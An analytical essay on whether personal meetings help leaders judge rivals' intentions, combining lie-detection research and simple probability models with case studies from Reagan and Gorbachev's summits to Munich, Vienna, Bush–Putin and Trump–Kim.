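Seeing another person may encourage cooperation even without conversation. In *The Interplay Between Face-to-Face Contact and Feedback on Cooperation During Real-Life Interactions*, Behrens and Kret (2019) had 58 pairs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, sometimes facing each other and sometimes with the view blocked. They also varied whether players received information about each other's past choices. People cooperated more when they could see their partner, and were more willing to cooperate again after the partner had defected. Wheeler's theory predicts such leniency between leaders who have bonded.

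The experiments therefore support the claim that meetings create a willingness to cooperate more strongly than the claim that they reveal intentions. Even this support is limited, because the players were mostly strangers with little at stake. They also had no history of hostility, unlike the leaders who interest Holmes and Wheeler.

### From student volunteers to heads of government

Bond and DePaulo's 46 groups of expert judges included police officers, customs officials, psychiatrists, auditors and criminals, but no diplomats or heads of government. The experts were slightly more suspicious than other people but, when both judged the same statements, no better at telling lies from truths. Experience alone is therefore not a good reason to think leaders are better at this, though they could be.

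Ekman has argued that people show more signs of lying when the lie matters to them, but the evidence is mixed. When researchers gave some speakers an extra incentive to be believed, judges could tell their lies from truths slightly more easily, but comparisons between studies showed no such advantage. Speakers with a strong motive to convince looked less honest whether or not they were lying. Bond and DePaulo think this is because people picture a liar as anxious and tormented, and a truthful person who fears disbelief can look the same. A sincere leader desperate to prevent a war could therefore be harder to believe than a relaxed liar.

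Preparation also helps deceivers. In 24 experimental comparisons, judges were less accurate about planned statements than unplanned ones, and planned statements seemed more honest. A leader's main assurances at a summit are usually planned. The findings give some support to Wong's interest in reactions to an unexpected proposal, though judges were only slightly more accurate about unplanned statements.

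Interpreters probably make sincerity even harder to judge. A leader who does not speak his rival's language sees the rival's face and hears his voice before learning what the words mean. At that moment he is not much better placed than the judges who watched silent video, who did little better than guessing. When he hears the translation, he has to match it to an expression that has already passed. The delay gives him more time to study his rival, but it also gives the rival more time to compose his next answer.

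Long acquaintance might help, since an observer who knows how a person normally behaves can notice a change. In 21 comparisons, people with some earlier exposure to the speaker were right 56 per cent of the time, against 52 per cent for those with none. They were also more inclined to think the speaker was honest. Bond and DePaulo report that even judgements between long-term acquaintances, including lovers, stay within a few percentage points of 50 per cent. Prediction games have given mixed results. The few players in Brosig's experiment who already knew each other predicted perfectly, but acquainted players in the first new study by Sparks and colleagues did no better than chance.

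Leaders have a large advantage over people in a laboratory because they don't have to decide on the spot whether someone is lying. When researchers ask people how they discovered a real lie, they usually say they learned the truth days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. They seldom mention the liar's behaviour at the time. A government can gather such evidence through satellites, diplomats and intelligence officers. A meeting can help if the rival makes specific claims that the government can check afterwards, but a transcript would be as useful for this as a memory of the rival's expression.

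Most volunteers are also amateurs at lying, while leaders, as the sceptics point out, are professionals. The experiments consistently find larger differences between speakers than between judges, so the rival's skill at concealment probably matters more than the leader's skill at detecting it. Unless high office selects for people who find lying unusually difficult, a likelihood ratio of 1.15 may overstate how well a leader can judge a rival who has decided to deceive him.

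## What the meetings between Reagan and Gorbachev changed

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev held four summits between November 1985 and June 1988. By the end of 1988 the Soviet Union had agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States, opened military sites to American inspectors, begun to leave Afghanistan and announced a large cut in its army. If meetings can reveal a rival's intentions or create trust, these summits are the most likely to show it.

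The records of the meetings are unusually full. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has published memoranda of conversation (the notes officials took in the room), Soviet notes of the same talks, notes of meetings of the Politburo (the Soviet Union's ruling committee), and the diary of Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev. Reagan also kept a diary. But notetakers sometimes leave things out to be tactful. In Washington in 1987, Reagan told an anecdote that offended Gorbachev, and the American notetaker chose to omit it, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* (1987). Historians know of it because George Shultz, the secretary of state, included it in his recollections.

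### What each man thought before they met

Reagan had softened his tone before Gorbachev came to power. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", but in a televised speech on 16 January 1984 he called for dialogue and spoke of the two peoples' common interest in peace. Gorbachev's appointment as general secretary in March 1985 did not immediately change American policy either. According to the State Department's Office of the Historian, the administration kept to an existing framework covering arms control, human rights, regional conflicts and bilateral relations.

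In a 1985 diary entry quoted by Power Line (2022), a conservative blog, Reagan called himself "too cynical" to accept that Gorbachev differed much from earlier Soviet leaders. He nevertheless invited Gorbachev to Washington on the day Gorbachev took office. In his autobiography, quoted in The New York Sun's *'A Different Sort of Russian'*, Reagan wrote that breaking down mistrust had to begin with "a personal relationship" between the two leaders.

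Gorbachev asked his adviser Alexander Yakovlev for an analysis of Reagan and received it the day after he became Soviet leader. According to the National Security Archive's *To the Geneva Summit* (2005), Yakovlev thought Reagan's positions were far from clear-cut and that a meeting would serve Soviet interests. Two days later Gorbachev told the Afghan leader, Babrak Karmal, that Soviet troops could not stay in Afghanistan forever. He had therefore settled on the direction of one of his most important later concessions, the withdrawal from Afghanistan, eight months before he met Reagan.

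### Geneva, November 1985

Both sides expected little of the Geneva summit, and officials had not drafted a closing statement. Reagan's *Diary Entry* (1985) for 17 November describes a pool house with a fireplace, where he hoped to get Gorbachev alone. Their first private talk took place two days later and, according to Reagan's *Diary Entry* for that day, lasted an hour instead of the planned 15 minutes. The National Security Archive's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1985) records that Reagan began by telling Gorbachev that the two of them could really talk now.

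Reagan and Gorbachev argued mostly about the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles, partly in space. Gorbachev feared that the United States would use it to put offensive weapons in orbit, or to shield itself after striking first. Reagan promised the United States would never do either and offered to share the technology. Gorbachev was not reassured, as a sceptic would have predicted, because a president planning a first strike would have made the same promise.

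Gorbachev may have learned why Reagan wanted SDI. At the first plenary session, he blamed American policy on arms manufacturers. In a private talk that afternoon, he said that, on a human level, he could understand how the idea had captivated Reagan's imagination. Editors at the National Security Archive conclude that he came to see SDI as a personal conviction, rooted in Reagan's horror of nuclear war. Reagan had explained this in a letter in April, but Gorbachev's reply in June still referred to "attack space weapons". If the editors are right, hearing the explanation in person affected Gorbachev more than reading it had.

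The evidence is weaker for Reagan. After Geneva he wrote to Gorbachev that he had been struck by Gorbachev's conviction that SDI was meant to secure an advantage. But he had already remarked in the April letter that Gorbachev saw SDI as an offensive weapon, so the meeting probably strengthened an existing impression.

Reagan and Gorbachev did not charm each other at their first summit. In an interview quoted by Raw Story (2009), Gorbachev recalled telling his staff after the first talk that Reagan was "a real dinosaur", and said Reagan had called him "a diehard Bolshevik". He was speaking 24 years later, but the evidence from the time is also mixed. A week after the summit, Gorbachev told a Communist Party conference that Reagan was "maneuvering" and that the main American positions had not changed. Chernyaev, who had heard about the talks second-hand, wrote in his diary that Reagan "did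 crack open after all". The Los Angeles Times (1985) reported that Gorbachev said publicly that "trust is not re-established easily".

One fairly clear consequence of the Geneva meeting was Gorbachev's public proposal in January 1986 to eliminate all nuclear weapons. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* describes how the Soviet General Staff had secretly drafted the plan by the summer of 1985. The drafters waited to present it until after Geneva, when Gorbachev had learned that Reagan also wanted abolition, and he accepted it enthusiastically.

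Many American officials treated Gorbachev's plan to abolish nuclear weapons as pure propaganda, according to the National Security Archive (2016), but Reagan did not. He wrote in his diary that "we'd be hard put to explain how we could turn it down", and added in February that any publicity stunt would become obvious once the two sides worked on the details. But the Pentagon and most allied governments opposed abolition, and Reagan's reply to Gorbachev addressed only medium-range missiles. Gorbachev concluded that Washington had dismissed the whole plan. Three months after meeting Reagan, he had misjudged Reagan's attitude to abolition, the aim they most clearly shared.

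### Reykjavik, October 1986

In September 1986 Gorbachev proposed a quick meeting to break the deadlock. His instructions to his planners on 4 October show that he wanted an agreement that would lead to eliminating all nuclear weapons, and that he was prepared to make concessions to get it. American officials did not foresee this. According to *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton 2006), Shultz expected only to prepare for a later summit, and a White House expert thought Gorbachev would be "coy" about attending one.

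Gorbachev instead offered to halve strategic weapons (those with the range to strike the other superpower's homeland) and to eliminate medium-range missiles from Europe. By the second day both men were talking about abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. The talks broke down over SDI because Gorbachev wanted strict limits on testing and Reagan refused. Reagan kept comparing missile defence to the gas masks that countries kept after banning chemical weapons, until Gorbachev complained that he had heard about gas masks ten times. Gorbachev also dismissed Reagan's renewed offer to share SDI, saying that the United States would not even share milking machines.

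Gorbachev's complaint that the United States would not share even milking machines suggests that he may have believed Reagan but not the American government. During the overnight talks between experts, Georgy Arbatov, an adviser in the Soviet delegation, said that the American proposals required "an exceptional level of trust" and that his side could not accept them.

According to the Soviet record of the last minutes of the meeting, Reagan said, "I think you didn't want to achieve an agreement anyway." The American record has only a polite exchange about regards to Reagan's wife. If Reagan said this and meant it, he had misjudged Gorbachev after two days in the same room, since the planning documents show that Gorbachev did want an agreement. But he may have said it only because he was angry.

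After the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev described Reagan differently to different audiences. On the flight home he told his aides that he was "even more of an optimist after Reykjavik" and that he understood Reagan was not completely free to decide. Two days later he told the Politburo that Reagan was a very primitive representative of the class enemy, with "a caveman outlook" and no intellectual power, according to the notes in the National Security Archive's *Session of the Politburo of the CC CPSU* (1986). He also said that Reagan had been unable to look him in the eye when they parted, and that the American representatives were people without conscience.

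Savranskaya and Blanton regard the insults as standard ideological criticism. Gorbachev had good reason to sound tough, because he had just offered enormous concessions and his listeners included the head of the KGB and others whose support he needed. He also had a reason to sound cheerful on the plane, because his delegation was returning from a failed summit. His later conduct fits the remarks on the plane better. On 30 October he and the Politburo discussed a new position that would allow some SDI tests outside the laboratory, a significant step towards Reagan's.

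### From Reykjavik to the Washington summit

At Reykjavik the Soviet side would agree on medium-range missiles only as part of a package with agreements on strategic weapons and SDI. Two days later Gorbachev told the Politburo that he would accept "only the package". On 26 February 1987 he persuaded the Politburo to negotiate on medium-range missiles separately. This decision made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty possible, and it came during a 14-month period in which the two leaders did not meet.

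The main argument for the decision came from a memorandum that Yakovlev had written the day before. According to the National Security Archive (2019), he argued that the right wing was strong in Washington, that the Iran–Contra scandal had weakened Reagan, and that only a major initiative could produce an arms agreement before Reagan left office. He did not base his case on trust in Reagan, or even on Soviet security. The Soviet Union was also about to resume nuclear testing and needed good news for European opinion. Yakovlev drew much of this from a visit by former American officials, including Henry Kissinger and Cyrus Vance, so in-person diplomacy did contribute to the decision.

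Savranskaya and Blanton also write that Gorbachev's fear of SDI had faded by early 1987, partly because Soviet scientists doubted it would work, and perhaps even more because two summits had created a new sense of trust. The scientists had told him before Reykjavik that cheap decoys could defeat missile defences, so their advice alone does not explain why his fear faded afterwards. But he remained frustrated with the Americans because he thought they were retreating from what he and Reagan had discussed.

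In Moscow in April 1987, Gorbachev made a more painful concession to Shultz by agreeing that the treaty would cover the Oka, a new Soviet missile whose tested range of 400 kilometres was below the treaty's lower limit of 500. To make this concession, he and his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, kept Marshal Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, out of that part of the meeting. Defence Minister Sokolov called the concession a "state crime". Gorbachev replaced Sokolov the next month, after a young West German embarrassed the air defence forces by landing a light aircraft in central Moscow.

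The Oka may have been a smaller sacrifice than it looked. An internal Soviet paper from October 1987 put its actual range at up to 600 kilometres and advised negotiators not to tell the Americans, even though the two sides were then completing their most cooperative treaty.

Gorbachev arrived in Washington on 7 December and signed the treaty with Reagan the next day. The Los Angeles Times' *Reagan and Gorbachev* reports that they had used formal titles until then, and that Reagan suggested using first names after the signing. Gorbachev wanted much more from the summit, including progress on strategic and chemical weapons and an end to arms shipments to Central America by both sides. Reagan had instructed his officials that the meeting must not complicate funding for defence and SDI, and the Americans did not take up the offer on Central America.

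Chernyaev, who drafted the report on the summit to the Politburo, wrote of Reagan's "incompetence" and said that real power lay with Vice President George H. W. Bush, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci and others around him. Gorbachev left that passage out. On 17 December he spoke very favourably of Reagan and told the Politburo that the two had talked as equals, each keeping his ideology to himself. Fourteen months earlier, he had likened Reagan to a caveman before much the same group. By now he had a treaty to defend, and praising the man who had signed it with him helped him defend it.

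### What "trust but verify" meant in practice

Reagan quoted the Russian proverb "trust but verify" at the treaty signing, as he had many times before. The treaty banned nuclear and conventional ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Each side had to eliminate its intermediate-range missiles within three years, according to the treaty article reproduced by the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

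Under the treaty, each side first gave the other a list of its missiles and their locations. Inspectors then visited the sites to check the numbers, watched the missiles being destroyed, and returned to confirm that each base had closed. For 13 years they could also make short-notice visits to listed sites, including former ones, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 for the next five, and 10 for the last five. The host had to get inspectors to a site within nine hours of their naming it. American inspectors also lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, because it made a long-range missile whose first stage looked like that of the banned SS-20. Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah.

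None of this allowed inspectors to go wherever they liked. In March 1987 the Soviet side had embraced inspection at any time and place, but Washington would not accept that on its own territory. In December Akhromeyev offered to let inspectors count the bombs on each bomber under a future treaty on strategic weapons, and the American negotiator Paul Nitze replied, "We cannot agree to that." Each side still had to rely on satellites and spies to find a missile hidden at an unlisted site.

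Inspection reduces the amount of trust an agreement requires. In the earlier model, a leader who cooperated with a cheat got 0, and he needed to be two-thirds sure of his rival. Suppose inspectors would catch the cheating early enough for him to respond, which raises that payoff to 1.5. Cooperation is now worthwhile when

4p + 1.5(1 − p) ≥ 3p + 2(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ 1/3.

Because the treaty provided for inspections, Reagan could sign it with much less confidence in Gorbachev than he would otherwise have needed. The Soviet offer of inspection was also evidence that the government intended to comply, since it would have had more to lose by letting inspectors in if it planned to hide missiles. Jack Matlock, then the American ambassador in Moscow, thought the new Soviet position on inspection became a symbol of growing trust between the two countries.

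### Moscow and the troop cuts of 1988

Gorbachev announced in February 1988 that Soviet troops would leave Afghanistan. When Reagan visited Moscow at the end of May, he stood in Red Square and took back the phrase "evil empire". Gorbachev had wanted to sign a treaty on strategic weapons in Moscow, but the two men never completed it while Reagan was in office.

Reagan's and Gorbachev's officials described the two leaders' relationship fairly unsentimentally. A White House official quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *The Moscow Summit* said that when Gorbachev felt he was being lectured, he tried to show up Reagan with technical knowledge, but Reagan declined to be drawn in. Arbatov said he had never heard Gorbachev complain about the relationship.

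In December 1988 Gorbachev told the United Nations that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by 500,000 men without asking for anything in return. The same day, he met Reagan on Governors Island in New York, their last meeting while Reagan was president. Intelligence estimates published by the National Security Archive show how much the speech surprised American officials.

### The rival causes on one timeline

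| Date | Between the leaders | Other developments |
|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | No contact | Reagan calls for dialogue |
| March 1985 | First letters | Gorbachev takes power and tells Karmal that Soviet troops will not stay |
| Summer 1985 | Letters about SDI | General Staff drafts its abolition plan |
| November 1985 | Geneva | |
| January 1986 | | Gorbachev proposes abolition by 2000 |
| October 1986 | Reykjavik | Gorbachev calls the Soviet economy "the main thing" |
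| February 1987 | No meeting | Gorbachev unties the package |
| March–April 1987 | No meeting | Gorbachev accepts intrusive inspection and gives up the Oka |
| December 1987 | Washington; INF Treaty | |
| February 1988 | No meeting | Gorbachev announces the withdrawal from Afghanistan |
| May–June 1988 | Moscow | |
| December 1988 | Governor's Island | Gorbachev announces troop cuts |

The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline was the main reason for the Soviet retreat, because the country could no longer afford its rivalry with much richer opponents. Gorbachev's words support this argument. He told the Politburo after Reykjavik that a disarmament agreement would have created better conditions for economic development, "and this is the main thing". Chernyaev's diary for January 1986 also describes the arms race as a burden that the country had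 to shed to revive.

Economic strain explains why Gorbachev wanted relief better than it explains what he did to get it. His predecessors also faced economic trouble, but they prepared for a long confrontation. At the meeting where Gorbachev called the economy the main thing, he also said that the leadership should not touch the defence budget. Giving up the Oka missile did him considerable political damage, and destroying it was expensive.

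American pressure is another possible explanation. Edward Rowny, an arms negotiator, says in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Edward L. Rowny* that "six years of firmness and patience" had begun to bring results at Reykjavik. Anatoly Dobrynin, who spent more than two decades as Soviet ambassador in Washington, thought Reagan's belligerence had produced the opposite of what Washington intended.

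Gorbachev's ideas and advisers explain the timing better than either of these. He promoted Yakovlev, Shevardnadze and Chernyaev, who wanted a different relationship with the West. They could build on studies from as early as 1968 in which the General Staff's experts had found that an army could not fight its way across a nuclear battlefield. Gorbachev also learned from foreign leaders other than Reagan. In March 1987 Margaret Thatcher explained to him why Europeans who remembered the Soviet invasions of Hungary and Czechoslovakia felt threatened by his army. This moved him, and he brought it up repeatedly in the Politburo. It is one of the clearest cases in these records of a leader changing his thinking because of what another leader told him in person.

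### Reagan's judgement against Weinberger's and the CIA's

According to American Foreign Relations, Defence Secretary Caspar Weinberger and other hard-liners opposed a summit in 1985, and Shultz had to persuade a wavering Reagan to go ahead. Two years later, Weinberger wanted to keep some medium-range missiles with non-nuclear warheads. Reagan overruled him, but sided with him against any flexibility on strategic weapons or SDI. Reagan trusted Gorbachev enough to accept a closely inspected treaty that heavily favoured America, but not enough to restrict SDI, which he cared about.

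Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director and its leading Soviet analyst, took the opposite view in a memorandum of 24 November 1987, where he called the reforms a "breathing space" before a further growth of Soviet power. He expected Gorbachev to accept only arms cuts that preserved existing Soviet advantages, and to keep protecting his clients in the developing world. By then Gorbachev had already accepted unequal cuts in missiles, and three months later he announced the withdrawal from Afghanistan.

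Reagan was closer to the truth than Gates about the next few years. Gates's larger forecast concerned what the Soviet Union would do once it had recovered, but it never recovered. Other CIA analysts had done better than Gates without having met Gorbachev. In September 1985 they expected him to show some willingness to devote fewer resources to defence, and before Geneva they correctly reported that he had low expectations of the summit.

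Reagan's success is also hard to attribute to his skill at reading people, because a president who believed every friendly Soviet leader would have been right about Gorbachev too. Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons for years and was pleased to find a Soviet leader who said he wanted the same.

### How the theories fit the record

Holmes thinks the summits let each leader perceive the other's specific intentions. This fits Geneva, where Reagan sensed that Gorbachev was eager for deep cuts and Gorbachev saw that SDI was more than a project of the arms industry. But Gorbachev later misjudged Reagan's reaction to the abolition plan, and Reagan accused him of not wanting an agreement that Gorbachev had come to Iceland to get. Reagan's offer to share SDI is also a problem for Holmes's view. Savranskaya and Blanton think the offer was apparently sincere, and Reagan made it in person at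 two summits without persuading Gorbachev to rely on it. If Gorbachev could see that Reagan meant it but expected the US government to refuse, reading Reagan correctly was of little use.

Wheeler argues that the meetings created a bond that allowed each man to interpret the other's actions generously. Gorbachev's optimism on the flight from Reykjavik is good evidence for this, because he had just suffered a public failure and blamed it partly on Reagan's circumstances. But in October 1987 he was still complaining that the Americans wanted to "squeeze as much as possible out of us". Reagan's fondness for "trust but verify" is also hard to reconcile with the kind of trust in which a leader no longer calculates the risk of betrayal. Wheeler could reply that Reagan needed inspections to satisfy the Senate, whatever his own feelings. The published documents do not show whether he would have signed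 a treaty without them.

Yarhi-Milo's work suggests that Reagan would rely on his encounters with Gorbachev while the CIA looked to military power, and the disagreement between Reagan and Gates in 1987 roughly fits that pattern. Her theory explains less well Reagan's speech of January 1984, which he gave before he had any impression of Gorbachev, and his welcome for the abolition plan, which owed much to his own beliefs. Gates also looked beyond military power in his memorandum, which was about why Gorbachev wanted reform. Because her theory is about how governments judge an adversary, it does not explain the change in Soviet policy.

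Kydd's reading relies on the costly acts. A Soviet leader who was planning aggression would have been unlikely to destroy twice as many missiles as his rival, admit inspectors, leave Afghanistan and cut his army. These acts explain well why American opinion of Soviet intentions improved after 1987, but not why Reagan took the abolition plan seriously in January 1986, before any of them. Gorbachev's view of the United States is even harder for Kydd to explain. Between Geneva and the untying of the package, the United States made no comparable sacrifice. It expelled Soviet diplomats and retreated from what Reagan had said at Reykjavik. If Gorbachev still became less afraid of the United States, as Savranskaya and Blanton believe, costly signals from Washington were not the reason.

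### What the meetings plausibly added

The meetings probably affected which concessions Gorbachev made and when, but they did not start the Soviet retreat. He had decided on its general direction before he met Reagan, and he made most of his concessions outside the meetings. The Geneva summit gave him a reason to adopt a nuclear abolition plan that the General Staff had been holding back. At Reykjavik the Soviet side agreed not to count British and French weapons and to remove its medium-range missiles from Europe, and the INF Treaty kept both terms. When Yakovlev argued for hurrying in 1987, his reasons were mostly about the American political calendar, but he also assumed that Reagan was a president worth signing with.

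On the American side, personal impressions and Soviet concessions may have worked together to build trust. Suppose a suspicious president starts with a 20 per cent estimate that Gorbachev is sincere, and that a sincere leader is four times as likely as a deceiver to accept a treaty like the INF Treaty. The treaty alone raises the estimate to 50 per cent. If the meetings separately supply evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, the estimate reaches the two-thirds threshold. With the ratio of 1.15 from the lie-detection experiments, it reaches only 53 per cent. Without the treaty, even meetings with the unusually high ratio of 2 would raise the estimate only to 33 per cent.

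The most useful missing document would be a record of what Gorbachev said just before the Politburo met on 26 February 1987. Editors at the National Security Archive think he and his closest colleagues had probably already decided to untie the package when they gathered in the Walnut Room, as they did before formal sessions. He had less need to perform in front of them. If he told them that he had watched Reagan at Reykjavik and was sure he would not attack, Holmes and Wheeler would have their best evidence yet. That evidence would support Wheeler in particular if Gorbachev also admitted that American policy had hardened. If he spoke only about the budget, the scientists' view of SDI and the American election, his impression of Reagan would have had little to do with the treaty.

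For Reagan, the equivalent would be his private estimates of Gorbachev's intentions, with his reasons, from the days before and after Geneva. A large change between them would support the view that the meeting mattered, because Gorbachev made no costly concession that week. A change that came only after Gorbachev had accepted inspectors in 1987 would support Kydd.

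## Summits where leaders misjudged each other or failed to agree

Reagan's trust in Gorbachev turned out well. Sceptics point instead to summits that turned out badly, but these can fail for different reasons. A leader may believe a rival who is lying. He may correctly judge that a rival is sincere, but the rival may later change his mind. Or the two may understand each other well but fail to agree because they want incompatible things. Only a false judgement of sincerity is direct evidence against the claim that leaders can read each other in person.

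### Chamberlain and Hitler, September 1938

Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany three times in September 1938 to prevent a war over the Sudetenland, the mainly German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. He first met Hitler at Berchtesgaden on 15 September. Four days later he wrote to his sister Ida that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face, but had the impression that Hitler "could be relied upon when he had given his word".

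Chamberlain had plenty of other evidence about Hitler. Hitler had ordered the murder of some of his own associates in 1934 and annexed Austria in March 1938. In August 1938 Ewald von Kleist-Schmenzin, a German conservative who opposed the regime, came to London and warned that Hitler had decided on war. Chamberlain thought such a man was bound to exaggerate. The British ambassador in Berlin, Nevile Henderson, was more hopeful. The National Archives' *Source 1b* reproduces a letter of 6 September in which he said the chances that Hitler's next big speech would mean peace or war were about 50-50, and guessed peace. The National Archives' *Source 1c* records that he also wanted British newspapers to abuse Hitler's advisers but give Hitler himself "a chance of being a good boy".

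Henderson had been in Berlin since 1937 and knew Hitler much better than Chamberlain did. In his memoir (Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019), he recalled going there determined to see the good side of the Nazi regime as well as the bad. An earlier ambassador, Horace Rumbold, had warned London about Hitler's aims in 1933, relying largely on *Mein Kampf*. Rumbold judged Hitler more accurately than Henderson did, perhaps because Henderson had decided beforehand what he hoped to find.

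Hitler gave Chamberlain an early reason to doubt his word. At Berchtesgaden, according to the British minute in The National Archives' *Source 2c*, Chamberlain said he personally did not object in principle to separating the Sudeten Germans from Czechoslovakia. He then persuaded his cabinet, the French and the Czechs to accept this. When the two leaders met again a week later at Godesberg, Hitler rejected the arrangement and demanded that German troops occupy the area almost at once. *GODESBERG PLAN*, a newspaper account of their exchanges in Papers Past, reports a reply in which Hitler claimed that no international agreement could take precedence over German rights.

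On 24 September the Auckland Star's *OUTCOME OF TALKS* (1938) reported a British correspondent's view from Berlin that Hitler was now demanding more than Chamberlain could accept. The same day, Chamberlain told his cabinet that he did not believe Hitler would deliberately deceive a man he respected. At Munich on 30 September he, Hitler, Mussolini and the French prime minister agreed to give Germany the Sudetenland. Three weeks later Hitler ordered his forces to prepare to destroy the rest of Czechoslovakia, and on 15 March 1939 they occupied Prague.

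Hitler formed an impression of Chamberlain too. Holmes told William & Mary that meeting a rival lets a leader read him, but "also means you can be read". Hitler judged correctly in September 1938 that Chamberlain would give way. In August 1939, just before invading Poland, he told his generals that their enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich, but Britain declared war 12 days after he spoke.

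### Whether Chamberlain sensed more than he admitted

Holmes accepts that Munich was a disaster but denies that Chamberlain misperceived Hitler. According to the University of Birmingham, Holmes read the letters in the Chamberlain Collection in Birmingham. As de Posch summarises his argument, Chamberlain came away slightly distrusting Hitler and knowing that he would use force to settle the crisis if he had to, but dropped these intuitions the next day, when his vanity led him to justify the trip in exaggerated terms.

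Chamberlain's letter to his sister Ida supports only half of this. He did notice that Hitler was ruthless, though he could have learned that without meeting him. But he also told her that Hitler would keep his word, so he was not simply hiding private doubts behind public confidence. Holmes could answer that Chamberlain often boasted to his sisters, and that vanity had distorted his memory in the four days before he wrote the letter. That may be true, but it would make the letter a poor record of anything he sensed in the meeting. A note from the night of 15 September expressing doubts about Hitler's word would be much better evidence.

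Hitler's willingness to threaten war over the Sudetenland did not mean he would break the agreement that gave it to him. He might have kept it because he had what he wanted. Chamberlain was right to believe the threat but wrong to believe Hitler's assurance that he would be satisfied, as one would expect from Trager's reasoning about private messages.

It is unclear how much Chamberlain's impression of Hitler affected his policy. Britain continued to rearm after Munich, so he still took the risk of betrayal into account. He also doubted that Britain was ready for war, and might have made the same concessions even if he had thought Hitler was a liar.

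### Kennedy and Khrushchev in Vienna, June 1961

Kennedy met Khrushchev on 3 and 4 June 1961, less than two months after the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs. Khrushchev threatened to sign a peace treaty with East Germany by December, which he said would end Western rights of access to West Berlin. Kennedy came away believing that the threat was serious. He told the journalist James Reston that the Bay of Pigs had persuaded Khrushchev that Kennedy was inexperienced and lacked courage.

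The other evidence about Berlin was mixed. Khrushchev had set a similar deadline in November 1958 and let it pass, but he was under more pressure by 1961 because large numbers of East Germans were leaving through West Berlin. In July Kennedy asked Congress for more troops and another $3.25 billion for defence. In August the East Germans, with Khrushchev's consent, began to build the Berlin Wall, and in October Khrushchev dropped his deadline. Kennedy may have overestimated Khrushchev's willingness to sign the treaty, or Kennedy's response may have deterred him.

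Neither leader at Vienna had falsely reassured the other. They agreed that Laos should be neutral, and disagreed about Berlin because they wanted different things there. Holmes's book uses the summit as an example of the limits of face-to-face interaction in resolving conflict, which seems fair.

The evidence is contradictory on whether Khrushchev thought Kennedy was weak after they met in Vienna. In his memoirs he spoke of Kennedy with respect, but some Soviet officials later recalled that he had found the president too young. A popular account holds that he sent nuclear missiles to Cuba in 1962 because he had decided at Vienna that Kennedy was too weak to object. However, he had also seen Kennedy hesitate at the Bay of Pigs, and he had other motives for sending the missiles, including defending Cuba and offsetting the large American lead in long-range weapons.

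If the Vienna summit did persuade Khrushchev that Kennedy was weak, he was mistaken, though nobody had deceived him. Kennedy was in severe back pain and unprepared for an argument about Marxism. A poor performance can look like reliable evidence of weak resolve because nobody would stage one, but an observer who doesn't know about the back pain will draw the wrong conclusion.

### Bush and Putin in Slovenia, June 2001

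Bush based his opinion of Putin partly on a story about a cross that Putin's mother had given him, which had survived a fire at his country house. Bush, a committed Christian, found the story moving. Putin had already told it to Larry King on American television nine months earlier. The public evidence was less reassuring. Putin was a former KGB officer who was fighting a brutal war in Chechnya, and two months before the summit a state-controlled gas company had taken over Russia's main independent television channel.

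For the next year Putin behaved much as Bush hoped. After the attacks of 11 September 2001 he accepted American bases in Central Asia, decided to close a Soviet-era listening post in Cuba, and reacted mildly when Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences. In May 2002 the two men signed an agreement to reduce nuclear weapons. Relations then worsened over Iraq, Ukraine and the expansion of NATO, and in August 2008 Russia invaded Georgia. In her memoir, Condoleezza Rice described a perception of naive trust in Putin that the administration could not shake off, though her remark reads like her own verdict in William & Mary's article.

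The timing of a betrayal can help to distinguish a liar from a leader who changed his mind. Suppose, as before, that a sincere leader has a 10 per cent chance of changing course each year, and that a deceiver always cheats. The chance that a sincere leader will have changed course within seven years is

1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52.

The invasion of Georgia is therefore about 1.9 times as likely if Putin was deceiving Bush in 2001 as if he was sincere, which lowers a 50 per cent chance that he was sincere to 34 per cent. Hitler occupied Prague less than six months after Munich. A sincere leader would change course that quickly only about 5 per cent of the time, so the occupation lowers a 50 per cent chance that Hitler was sincere to about 5 per cent, and his military orders remove the remaining doubt.

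Holmes similarly defends Roosevelt and Churchill. According to de Posch, he does not think they misread Stalin at Yalta in 1945 and sees the Soviet interventions of the following years as the real failure. People can defend any misplaced trust by saying the other side changed later, so the defence needs evidence from the time. Putin's conduct in 2001 and 2002 is some evidence in Bush's favour, although a war against the Taliban also suited Russia.

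### Trump and Kim in Singapore and Hanoi, 2018 and 2019

Days before he met Kim Jong Un in Singapore in June 2018, Trump said he would know within the first minute whether Kim was serious. Afterwards he said he trusted Kim and announced that North Korea was no longer a nuclear threat. Kim had suspended nuclear and long-range missile tests in April, which was some evidence of good faith. But North Korea had abandoned agreements made in 1994 and 2005. In January 2019 the American director of national intelligence told the Senate that North Korea was unlikely to give up all its nuclear weapons.

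In his joint statement with Trump, Kim promised to work towards the "complete denuclearization of the Korean Peninsula". The Americans took this to mean that North Korea would disarm, but North Korean officials had long taken it to include an end to the American nuclear threat against them. Kim could therefore have made the promise sincerely without planning to do what Trump expected.

Trump and Kim had to be more specific in Hanoi in February 2019. Kim offered to dismantle the nuclear complex at Yongbyon in return for relief from the most important United Nations sanctions. Trump wanted him to give up more, and left without an agreement. Trump was right to expect restraint in long-range missile testing, which Kim did not resume until 2022. But Kim resumed short-range tests within months of the summit and kept producing material for bombs, so Trump was wrong if he expected disarmament.

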